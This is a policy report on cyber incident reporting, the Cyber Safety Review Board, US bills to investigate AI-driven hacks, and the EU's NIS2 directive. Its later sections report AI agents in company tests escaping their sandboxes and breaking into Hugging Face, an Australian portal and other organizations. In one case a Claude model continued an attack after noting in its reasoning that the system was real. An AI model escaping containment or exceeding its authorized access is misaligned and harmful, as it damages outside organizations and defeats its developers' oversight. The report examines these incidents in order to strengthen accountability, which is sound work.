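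The law gave CISA until October 2025 to finish the rule. CISA missed that deadline and set a new one of May 2026. It planned public meetings for March and April, postponed them when Homeland Security lost its funding, and held them in June with more than 1,200 participants. It also missed its next target, September. MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes September Date for Final Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* reports that many commenters had asked in writing for a narrower rule and clearer terms.

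The final version of the rule, which CISA sent to the White House in October, was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). CISA had not made the text public, so the 316,000 figure may no longer apply. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that the rule will take effect in early 2027. For now, companies report to CISA voluntarily. On 9 November, CISA published a more detailed reporting form that uses a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods, so that analysts can spot the same intruder in different reports.

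### Telling investors about an attack

Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, has required publicly traded companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. An attack is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that this duty will continue alongside CIRCIA.

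The SEC's rule is a poor substitute for reporting to CISA because it is based on harm to shareholders. A spy who copies a small part of a phone company's call records may do great harm to national security with negligible effect on the share price. A town-owned waterworks has no shareholders to inform. The disclosure also has to describe the attack's effect on the business, but defenders at other companies need to know which server the intruder used and how.

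Publicity can also help criminals. In November 2023, before the rule had taken effect, the ransomware gang ALPHV complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the attack, apparently to increase the pressure on the company to pay. A company can delay disclosure if the attorney general finds that disclosing would endanger national security or public safety, but an ordinary ransomware victim will rarely qualify. A confidential report to CISA is less likely to help criminals in this way.

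### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Reports can show that many companies are losing data through the same product. Somebody has to question the people responsible to find out why the product was weak and why its maker didn't fix it. Biden's May 2021 executive order on cybersecurity provided for a Cyber Safety Review Board to do this, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes (PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*).

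The Cyber Safety Review Board had 15 members, some government officials and others full-time employees of private companies. They served part-time and could not compel anyone to testify or hand over documents. In April 2023 DHS published *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), a draft law that would have made the board permanent. The Washington Times (2024) reported that DHS also wanted the board to have subpoena power, and that senators were still considering what powers to give members who worked in industry. With that power, an employee of one cloud company could have helped force a competitor to reveal its internal documents. Congress did not pass the bill.

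### What the board found at Microsoft

The board's most important report, published in April 2024, was about a Chinese espionage group that in 2023 had read email hosted by Microsoft. The group had obtained a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to create digital passes for users who have logged in. Anyone with the key can forge a pass and open a mailbox without its owner's password. The stolen key dated from 2016 and was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for government and business accounts too. The hackers got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, at 22 organizations.

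The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023, using detailed activity logs that it paid Microsoft extra for. Microsoft should have retired the old key in 2021. It had been replacing such keys by hand but stopped that year after a replacement caused a major outage.

The board concluded that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also criticized the company for being slow to correct a misleading public explanation. In September 2023 Microsoft had said that the hackers probably found the key in data saved after a system crash. By November it had told the board that it had no evidence of this, but it did not correct its public statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

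Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. Microsoft also linked part of its senior executives' pay to security and told employees to put security ahead of new features. The report was not the only cause of these changes, since Microsoft had started a security program in November 2023 and disclosed two months later that Russian hackers had broken into its executives' email.

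The Microsoft case is the best evidence that a board without subpoena power can be useful. But Microsoft sells a great deal of software to the government, which gave it a strong reason to cooperate. A company with no such contracts could more easily have refused. Subpoena power would not have answered the main question, how the hackers got the key, because Microsoft did not know and no longer had the logs that might have shown it.

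### Why plane crashes have a stronger investigator

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board, which had barely begun investigating Salt Typhoon. Four Democratic senators later asked the department to bring the board back, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*.

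The NTSB is harder to close because Congress established it by statute and made it independent of the Transportation Department. It has full-time investigators and can issue subpoenas. Airlines and manufacturers help it gather facts, but its own staff write the analysis, so it can use the industry's expertise without letting competitors judge each other. The law also bars the use of its conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes companies less afraid to cooperate. But the statute doesn't completely shield board members from politics, and Trump removed one in May 2025.

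The NTSB cannot give airlines orders. Its recommendations matter partly because the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground aircraft, must respond to those addressed to it. The cyber board's recommendations often had no such regulator behind them. Crashes are also easier to investigate because they are hard to hide and usually leave wreckage, whereas a company may conceal a break-in and its computers may delete the evidence automatically. Publishing a report on a break-in can also show attackers which weaknesses are still open, a risk that air-safety reports do not carry.

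### Two bills for investigating AI-driven hacks

In 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped test environments at several AI companies and broke into other organizations' systems. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act on 24 September, arguing that the public was learning about these attacks piecemeal from companies with little incentive to admit failure. In one case, described in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI's agents in June breached a statistics portal used by an Australian government agency. The company learned of the breach in August, and Australia's prime minister said that it notified his government only on 10 September, through a general email inbox.

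Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act in the House on 18 November. The board they propose would also investigate major cyberattacks that do not involve AI.

| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | Independent agency | Homeland Security | Independent board that coordinates with the Commerce Secretary | CISA |
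| Members | Five, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms | 15 part-time officials and industry experts | Five, chosen as at the NTSB, with no more than three from one party | Subject to rules on membership and conflicts of interest |
| Evidence | Subpoenas | Voluntary cooperation | Subpoenas | Subject to rules on access to information |
| Power to regulate | None | None | None | None |

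Markey's board would work "without assigning legal fault or liability." It would employ engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts, and would have to publish its findings and recommendations. It would also study near misses and run a voluntary, anonymized system for reporting them, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. Pilots have had a confidential system of this kind since 1976. It works partly because the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalize a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. An engineer at an AI company might need similar protection against being penalized by her employer.

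The bill may be too narrow to cover some of the attacks that prompted it. It concentrates on federal systems and critical infrastructure, and one of the breached systems, an Australian government portal, is neither. The board might still be able to study that breach as a sign of a wider weakness.

The ROOT CAUSE Act would require published criteria for choosing cases and a majority vote to open each investigation (ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*). These requirements would make it harder to use the board against a political target. The board's reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability (Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*). Putting the board inside CISA is a weakness, because some investigations would have to examine CISA's own conduct, such as its decision to withhold the 2022 report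 on the phone networks.

Neither bill had become law by early December, and both will expire in January when the current Congress ends unless it passes them first. Democrats will have a large majority in the next House but only a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will need Republican help to reach the 60 Senate votes required to end debate, and Trump could veto whatever passed. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats are planning their own investigations of AI companies, while Republicans complain that the government isn't enforcing existing laws. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas without a new law, but they have few engineers who could reconstruct what an AI agent did.

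## Making security duties binding across sectors: the EU's NIS2 Directive

In late 2026 the United States still had no law in force requiring operators in every sector to report serious cyberattacks, and had never had one requiring them all to take precautions. The European Union adopted both duties in December 2022. Its *Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), usually called NIS2, sets security and reporting rules for 18 sectors, enforced through inspections and fines. A directive binds national governments, so each country has to pass its own law to apply it to companies, a step called transposition. Most countries did this late, and some had still not finished two years after the deadline.

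### How a company works out whether NIS2 applies

Under the first directive, from 2016, each government chose which operators to regulate. The European Union found in a review that governments had made very different choices, which raised costs for companies working across borders and could leave some countries more vulnerable. NIS2 mostly replaces those choices with a test that a company can apply to itself.

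The company first checks whether its activity is on either of two lists. The first covers 11 sectors "of high criticality", including energy, transport, banking, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. The second covers seven others, such as waste, chemicals, food and some manufacturing. The company then checks its size. The rules generally apply to companies with at least 50 employees, and to smaller ones whose turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million, as ICT&health's *Cyberbeveiligingswet* explains for Dutch healthcare. A company counts as large if it has at least 250 employees, or if its turnover exceeds €50 million and its balance sheet exceeds €43 million.

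Large companies on the first list are "essential entities", and most other covered companies are "important entities". The table applies the test to hypothetical companies, assuming the small ones also have small turnovers.

| Company | List | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity distributor, 3,000 employees | First | Large | Essential |
| Private hospital, 120 employees | First | Medium | Important |
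| Carmaker, 9,000 employees | Second | Large | Important |
| Mobile carrier, 100 employees | First | Medium | Essential, under a special rule for telecoms |
| Internet provider, 20 employees | First | Small | Important, because telecoms have no minimum size |
| Waterworks, 6 employees | First | Small | Not covered unless the government designates it |

A government can designate a small operator if, for example, its failure could seriously affect public safety. This power is necessary because size is a crude measure of danger, and six people can run a whole town's water supply. But it restores some of the national discretion that the size rule was meant to remove. Governments can also decide whether to include local authorities, and the directive exempts public bodies that work in defense, national security or policing. Banks mostly follow a separate EU law on financial firms' computer systems.

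### The same duties for both classes

Essential and important entities owe the same security measures. Article 21 lists ten kinds, which the table applies to the electricity distributor.

| Required measure | What the distributor might do |
|---|---|
| Risk analysis and security policies | Work out which control rooms an intruder could reach |
| Incident handling | Keep staff on call who can isolate a substation's network |
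| Business continuity | Store backups offline and practice operating breakers by hand |
| Supply-chain security | Check the contractor that maintains its equipment remotely |
| Secure purchasing, development and maintenance | Track new flaws and decide when to patch them |
| Checks on whether the measures work | Hire testers to try to break in |
| Basic security habits and training | Teach staff to recognize fraudulent emails |
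| Cryptography | Encrypt commands sent to remote equipment where appropriate |
| Staff security, access control and equipment lists | Close the accounts of people who leave |
| Multifactor authentication and secure communications | Require a second login step where appropriate |

The last two measures cover the weakness that let criminals into Colonial Pipeline, a disused account that needed only a password. But most of the list is as general as NIST's framework, and the measures only have to be "appropriate and proportionate", so an inspector and a company can disagree about what the law requires. The Commission, the EU's executive body, has written more detailed rules for some digital businesses, including cloud providers.

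Companies may consider cost, but they must also consider how an incident would affect society and the economy. Article 21 may therefore require a utility to monitor logins even when this costs the utility more than it saves, if the monitoring also protects customers. The article doesn't give a formula for weighing customers' losses.

Article 20 requires a company's management body, usually its board, to approve the security measures, oversee them and take training. National law must make it possible to hold the body's members liable for violations. ICT&health notes that this doesn't make Dutch directors personally liable for every breach, though it does make it harder for them to blame the IT department for decisions they never reviewed.

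### Reports after 24 hours, 72 hours and a month

A company must report an incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable harm to others. The reports go to the national incident response team or the supervising authority. If a hospital company discovers ransomware at 10 a.m. on Monday, it has these deadlines:

- **By 10 a.m. on Tuesday:** an early warning that says whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the attack could affect other countries.
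- **By 10 a.m. on Thursday:** a notification with a first assessment of the damage and any threat indicators it has found.
- **One month after that notification:** a final report on the likely cause, the damage and the repairs. If the attack is still going on, the company sends a progress report and finishes the final one within a month of dealing with the incident.

The pending American rule has no equivalent of the 24-hour warning. Even a warning with few details is useful, because an authority that receives three on the same morning will know the problem is more than local. NIS2 also requires the authority to reply, within 24 hours if possible, and to offer advice if the company asks.

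Under the directive, reporting an incident must not in itself increase a company's liability, but a significant incident can justify a special audit of an essential entity. A company that reports a break-in may therefore prompt an inspection. CISA avoids this conflict because it has no power to punish. The conflict remains in the Dutch system. Companies there report to the national cyber center, which passes the reports to the sector's regulator, according to Legal 500's *Dutch NIS2 Implementation Completed* (2026).

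Authorities can also make an incident public, or order the company to do so, when disclosure would help contain it or otherwise serve the public interest. The French bill would give this power to ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency (Loupia, 2026, *Projet de loi NIS 2*). That could make it harder for a French phone company to keep a break-in quiet than it was for AT&T and Verizon.

### Supervision before and after something goes wrong

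The two classes of company differ mainly in how authorities supervise them.

| | Essential entity | Important entity |
|---|---|---|
| When authorities check | At any time, including random checks | When they have some sign of a violation |
| Audits | Regular, targeted and special audits | Targeted audits |
| Maximum fine that national law must allow | At least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | At least €7 million or 1.4 percent, whichever is higher |
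| If the company ignores orders | Authorities can seek to suspend its license or temporarily bar its chief executive | The directive doesn't require these last two powers |

A tip from an employee could be enough to start after-the-fact supervision, even if no attack has occurred. But an important entity that shows no outward sign of a problem may never be inspected.

If the electricity distributor has a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, 2 percent is €40 million. That is more than €10 million, so national law must allow a maximum fine of at least €40 million. A country may set a higher maximum, but every fine must be proportionate, so the authority may impose a much smaller one. The percentages raise the required maximum only when turnover exceeds €500 million, the point at which 2 percent equals €10 million and 1.4 percent equals €7 million. If the company belongs to a larger group, the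 whole group's turnover counts.

A fine of €40 million would be four times the dollar amount of NERC's 2019 cybersecurity settlement, but its deterrent effect depends on the chance of getting caught. If the distributor saves €5 million a year by neglecting security and has a one in ten chance each year of being fined, its expected annual fine is €4 million, so neglect is still profitable. At a one in five chance, the expected fine is €8 million, more than it saves. More inspections can therefore deter neglect, just as higher fines can, and they can also find weaknesses before attackers do.

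Public bodies face weaker enforcement under the directive. Authorities cannot use its powers to suspend public bodies' services or bar their managers, and each country decides whether to fine them. France's bill exempts state and local bodies from fines, according to Loupia. This makes some sense, because taxpayers would pay the fines. But public administration was the most frequent target in the year to June 2025, with 38 percent of the incidents recorded by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*.

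### Most countries missed the deadline

Governments had until 17 October 2024 to transpose NIS2. On 28 November, the Commission sent formal notices to 23 of the 27 member states (European Commission, *The Commission calls on 23 Member States to fully transpose the NIS2*, 2024). Only Belgium, Croatia, Italy and Lithuania did not receive one.

The next step is a reasoned opinion, a final warning before court, which the Commission sent to 19 countries in May 2025. Euronews' *Eight EU countries still missing cyber rules for critical sectors* (2025) counted eight countries without rules that August. This count was too low because it left out Germany, whose law took effect only in December.

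On 8 July 2026 the Commission referred Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice. It asked for a lump sum and daily penalties until each country reported full transposition, according to Hunton's *European Commission Refers Four Member States to CJEU Over NIS2 Transposition Delays*. The four have since made different progress:

- **The Netherlands** finished first. Its law took effect on 15 August 2026 and covers about 8,100 organizations plus government bodies.
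- **France** is close. The National Assembly passed its bill by 464 votes to 64 on 17 November, but a joint committee and then both chambers still had to approve a final text, according to Alliancy's *NIS 2*.
- **Ireland** was still working on its bill in August. The responsible minister expected to report transposition by the end of 2026.
- **Spain** had not published a comparable timetable when the Commission went to court, and its progress since then is unclear.

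Penalties are a limited threat to governments. According to The Record, governments rarely pay because they usually pass the missing law while the case is under way, and the Commission then withdraws the case. Ireland did have to pay €4.5 million in an earlier case. *Ireland faces EU financial sanctions over NIS2 delay* (Kitson, 2026) cites an estimate by the insurance broker Aon that the NIS2 case could cost the country €2.8 million plus daily penalties. A government can easily afford that, whereas a large electricity company that ignored the same rules could face a fine many times higher.

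France's delay in transposing NIS2 shows that a bill can stall for reasons that have little to do with its security rules. The Senate passed the bill in March 2025 and an Assembly committee approved it that September, but the full Assembly did not take it up until October 2026, according to ChannelNews' *La transposition de NIS 2 entre dans sa phase finale*. Loupia attributes the delay to a dispute over encryption. Disputes over other issues seem to delay cybersecurity bills in the United States too, where an argument about online speech has held up renewal of the 2015 information-sharing law.

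### A law on the books and companies not yet ready

Companies don't necessarily know when a new law applies to them. On the evening of 13 August 2026, the Dutch register had 2,942 entries, or 29 to 37 percent of the 8,000 to 10,000 organizations that the government expected the law to cover (Monterie, 2026, *Helft organisaties mist deadline registratie Cyberbeveiligingswet (NIS2)*). Registration became compulsory two days later, so the low count shows poor preparation but not yet widespread noncompliance.

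France plans to phase in the new rules gradually. The old rules covered about 500 organizations, according to Laurence's *Loi Cybersécurité*, and estimates of how many the new rules will cover range from 15,000 to more than 18,000. ANSSI's head, Vincent Strubel, told the Assembly that the agency would begin by teaching companies what to do and move toward penalties over time. He aims for full compliance by the end of 2028, six years after the EU adopted the directive.

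Authorities are this patient partly because their capacity is limited. An agency with 50 inspectors who each complete ten audits a year would need 30 years to audit 15,000 organizations once. The directive lets authorities concentrate on the greatest risks, and it generally makes essential entities pay for targeted audits by independent bodies. Outside auditors add capacity, but given the experience of the Common Criteria, authorities should choose or at least approve them.

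### The proposed amendments

On 20 January 2026, with several countries still late, the Commission proposed changing the directive. It said the amendments would give companies more legal clarity and make compliance easier, according to The Brussels Times' *EU takes four states to court over cybersecurity law failures*. Officials have said that a lack of legal clarity and the difficulty of complying contributed to the delays.

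The main change in the Commission's proposal would be a new category of "small mid-caps", companies larger than medium-sized businesses but with fewer than 750 employees. Many of them that are now classed as "essential" would be classed as "important" instead. The Commission estimated that the proposal would help 28,700 companies, of which 22,500 are small mid-caps and the rest are smaller. The proposal would also clarify which country supervises a company that works in several, standardize the collection of data on ransomware and give ENISA a larger role in cross-border supervision. A separate proposal from November 2025 would let companies use a single portal to file the incident reports required by several EU laws.

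The portal is a good idea because it would let companies file one report instead of several, which American companies also want. The new category is a harder choice because it would let inspectors spend more time on the largest companies but end routine checks on a power distributor with 600 employees, even though a failure there could black out a city. Governments could still designate such a company as essential, but they would first have to recognize the need. The timing is also awkward for France, which may have to amend its law soon after passing it.

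### Whether companies have become safer

For its 2024 report on cybersecurity investment, ENISA surveyed 1,350 organizations across the EU and found that they spent 9 percent of their IT budgets on security, up 1.9 percentage points from 2022. But the share of IT staff who worked on security fell from 11.9 to 11.1 percent in a year, and 89 percent of the organizations said they would need more security staff to comply with NIS2. About a third of the small and medium-sized ones said they could not ask for the extra money they needed.

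These figures are consistent with the idea that organizations increase their security budgets when a law is coming, but they don't prove it. Ransomware was also a reason to spend, and the survey had added sectors that earlier editions left out. We can't yet learn much from fines either, because many national laws are new and authorities such as ANSSI intend to be lenient at first.

None of this shows whether companies suffer fewer or milder attacks. Éric Bothorel, who helped steer the French bill through the Assembly, told the news agency AFP that earlier adoption would probably have made attacks less effective and perhaps less frequent. This is plausible, but he was defending his own bill and gave no figures. Counts of reported incidents would not settle the question, because the new reporting duty will raise them.

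Delays in adopting NIS2 into national law give researchers a chance to test whether its duties improve security. They could compare similar hospitals in Belgium, which met the deadline, and the Netherlands, which was almost two years late. They could also compare companies just above and just below 50 employees in the same country. Companies below that limit mostly have no duty to report incidents, so researchers would need evidence that doesn't depend on companies' own reports, such as insurance claims or scans for unpatched servers.

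### What the breadth is worth

NIS2 does several things that the American system does not. Its duties apply to water and power companies alike, without a separate statute for each sector. An authority can demand evidence from an essential entity before an attack, and a board that ignores the authority's orders risks a fine and possibly the removal of its chief executive. The duties are also hard to undo. A new majority at the FCC withdrew the telephone security ruling after ten months, but repealing NIS2 would require a Commission proposal and the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

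The drawback is that the duties take effect slowly and differ from one country to the next. Member states may add stricter rules, and Dutch rules set different reporting thresholds for different sectors. A company operating in five countries may still need separate legal advice in each, which is much of what the directive was supposed to prevent.

For essential entities, binding duties still look better than voluntary promises, provided that authorities inspect them. The advantage is less clear for the much broader group of important entities. A food company that no inspector visits is in nearly the same position as an American company that says it follows NIST's framework, except that the food company's directors may be held accountable for neglect after an attack. Europe might have got most of the benefit sooner by starting with fewer companies and enough inspectors to check them.

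### Britain's narrower bill

The United Kingdom, which left the EU before NIS2, still uses rules based on the 2016 directive. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would extend them to larger data centers, many companies that manage other firms' IT, and businesses that remotely control at least 300 megawatts of consumer appliances, according to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*. Regulators could also designate critical suppliers. Felix's *Building a resilient nation* says companies would have to file incident reports within 24 and 72 hours and could be fined up to £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, twice the percentage that NIS2 requires for essential entities. The bill had reached its report stage in the House of Lords by September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. On 19 October the government proposed an amendment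 to help it learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Felix presents the bill as a response to attacks such as the one on Jaguar Land Rover, which may have cost the economy up to £2.1 billion. The bill does not cover carmakers, however, whereas NIS2 would treat one of that size as an important entity.

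## Deciding whether an AI developer is a victim or a source of hazard

The security rules for power companies, hospitals and telephone carriers are all written for attacks by someone other than the operator. A careless operator may make an attack easy, but doesn't carry it out. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Most cyber defense instruments would have protected OpenAI from hackers but would not have helped Hugging Face.

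A frontier AI developer can be a target of theft or sabotage, a supplier on which others depend, the maker of a tool that criminals misuse, or the operator of AI agents that cause harm themselves. One company can have all of these roles in the same week, so it makes more sense to classify each incident than to classify the company.

### Who bears the loss in each role

| The developer's role | Who bears most of the loss | Instruments that fit |
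|---|---|---|
| Target | The developer, and outsiders if a thief uses the model against them | Threat intelligence, shared indicators, security standards |
| Supplier | Customers and the people they serve | Secure development standards, contracts, liability |
| Maker of a misused tool | Strangers whom the criminals attack | Monitoring of accounts, reports of misuse, stronger defenses at likely victims |
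| Operator of harmful agents | Strangers whose systems the agents enter | Containment duties, prompt notice to victims, independent investigation, liability |

As a target of attack, an AI developer is much like a utility. Its most valuable asset is its model weights, the numbers that store what a model learned in training, and it has strong commercial reasons to guard them. It has less reason to consider the harm to others if a thief uses a stolen model to attack hospitals. Existing cyber defense tools suit developers as targets, and the government already uses some of them. AFCEA reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has urged AI companies to protect themselves against distillation campaigns.

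As a supplier, a developer can pass one weakness on to many customers. In July 2025, an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of an Amazon coding assistant with 964,000 installations. Only a syntax error stopped them from running, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026). Few customers could have inspected that update, so it would be cheaper to make the supplier check it once. In May 2026, CISA and its foreign partners published guidance for organizations that adopt AI agents (CISA, 2026). Such guidance can help a hospital limit what an agent can access, but the hospital cannot repair a flaw in the model.

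### Criminals who use AI agents

On 30 November 2026, CISA warned that attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs in which a language model automates stages of a break-in. The agency said in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organizations. A spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attackers had breached, according to Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026).

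The FBI had warned about one of these frameworks, ARTEX, on 13 November. ARTEX is an open-source tool for testing a network's defenses, but criminals have used it in attacks. In some incidents they gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target, according to Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026). After compromising a cloud backup service, attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. The FBI's figure counts attempts, so it doesn't show how many customers were breached.

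CISA says that the frameworks exploit the same weaknesses with the same techniques as before, only faster and against more targets. It therefore recommends familiar precautions, such as prompt patching and multifactor authentication. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, whereas agents are cheap enough to examine everyone closely. If he is right, a water utility that serves 3,000 people can no longer count on attackers ignoring it.

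All of CISA's advice is for potential victims. The agency named the frameworks but not the models that power them, so it is unclear whether any AI developer could have stopped these attacks. When attackers use a model that runs on the developer's computers, the developer can spot them and close their accounts. Anthropic closed accounts in 2025 after it found a Chinese state group using its coding tool against about thirty organizations. Anthropic later said that the group had used no more techniques than medium-risk attackers, and that it stood out because an AI agent coordinated the work. A developer that looks only for exotic techniques could therefore miss such a campaign. When attackers download a model and run it themselves, the developer has no account to close, so nearly all the protection has to come from the victims' own defenses.

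### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities and ran them in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The models got out and looked for answers to the test problems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and data.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took limited private data and obtained credentials to its messaging platform. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI's first report on the incident (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models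 on its site.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. It contained the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and described it publicly on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company linked it to the intrusion a day later. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reconstructs the sequence from an OpenAI conference talk. By his account, OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they no longer worked.

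OpenAI could have acted sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was.

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to write another. Fortune (2026) reports that the groups' 91-page report covers only 7 to 13 July, the dates OpenAI asked them to examine. That period excludes the warnings in May and the six days between 13 July and OpenAI's first alert. An investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board would have chosen its own dates.

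OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Alignment means that a model does what its developers intend. Security standards such as NIST's framework would have helped isolate the test environment, but utilities' security checklists don't cover software that actively works to get around their controls.

### Three breaches in Anthropic's tests

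OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Within two days, it found that Claude models had broken into three real organizations, the first in April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The test instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment.

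In the most serious case, a model took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. It eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued the attack. Another model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's network. The third model broke into a company's application and stopped after concluding that the company was not part of the test.

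Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. The distinction affects the fix, since a correct network setting would have prevented all three incidents, but it makes no difference to the organizations whose data the models took. The judgment is also Anthropic's own, and the company was still discussing an independent review with METR when it published its account.

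| Incident | Who was harmed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face and the holders of four accounts elsewhere | Hugging Face, then OpenAI several days later |
| Claude models in tests, from April | Three organizations and others that ran the malicious software | Anthropic, in July; the two organizations it had reached by then had noticed nothing |
| OpenAI agents at an Australian government statistics portal, June | The agency that used the portal | OpenAI, in August; it told the government in September |

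Hugging Face has an able security team, but the other victims seem to have depended on the developer to find the breach and tell them. The 2022 incident-reporting law would not have filled this gap even if it had been in force, because it requires companies to report only attacks they suffer. Under that law, OpenAI might have had to report that its agents also gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters, but not what they did to Hugging Face.

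### The proposal to designate AI as critical infrastructure

In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked the president to make AI the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. The sector would include the companies that train models, the data centers that run them, the makers of specialized chips and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. The group argues that hospitals, banks and government agencies increasingly depend on a handful of models, so an attack on one model could spread to all of these institutions. Iran had already struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) made a similar case in June, pointing out that no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on a data center.

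Under CISA's four-part test for new sectors, the companies must share a common function, their disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must be inadequate, and coordination must be likely to help. President Biden's 2024 memorandum did not add space systems or the bioeconomy to the list of sectors. Officials said that space was already part of many other sectors and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that AI has no adequate regulator and faces threats of its own, such as the theft of model weights. Its argument about threats is good, but the objection to adding space also applies to AI, because cloud and software companies already belong to the information technology sector.

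*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that designation gives companies access to incident response, security software and tailored threat intelligence, often for free. Designation also affects which companies agencies help first. The group seeking it for AI wants CISA to lead the new sector, but Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects departments to fight over the job. CISA is already short of staff, so AI companies would compete with water utilities for its help.

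### Why designation creates no duties toward outsiders

If AI had been a designated sector in July, Hugging Face could have asked CISA for help with its investigation, and OpenAI could have received intelligence about foreign hackers. OpenAI could still have run the same test in the same environment, because designation doesn't give the lead agency power to regulate. Chemical plants, for example, remained in a critical sector after their mandatory security program ended.

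Beyond designation, the group asks Congress to have CISA audit the physical, cyber and personnel security of AI data centers and work with companies on enforceable standards. These duties would be binding, but they would mainly require companies to keep intruders out. The group also says that designation would bring AI companies under the 2022 reporting law. But CISA's draft rule already covers any large company in the information technology sector, which would probably include OpenAI. The group addresses the governance of frontier developers in a separate blueprint, so it isn't claiming that designation would be enough.

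Protecting a company before deciding its obligations to others is also risky. Once officials have declared a developer vital to the economy, they may hesitate to stop it from running a dangerous model, much as governments hesitate to let a large bank fail.

### Software vendors were a source of risk before AI

Cyber policy has dealt with hazardous suppliers for years. SolarWinds sent its customers a corrupted update, and Microsoft left active an old signing key that spies used to get into government mailboxes. Both companies were victims of spies, and their customers became victims through them.

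CISA responded in 2023 with a campaign called Secure by Design, which asks software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security instead of leaving them to configure and patch unsafe products. In May 2024, 68 companies signed a voluntary pledge, and more than 300 had signed by early 2025. Each promised to work toward measurable progress within a year on seven goals:

- getting more customers to use multifactor authentication
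- reducing default passwords
- reducing entire classes of software flaw
- getting more customers to install patches
- publishing a policy that lets researchers look for flaws and report them
- publishing fuller records of known flaws
- giving customers better evidence of intrusions

The last goal addresses the problem of Microsoft's paid-for logs. But the pledge has no legal force, and companies report on their own progress.

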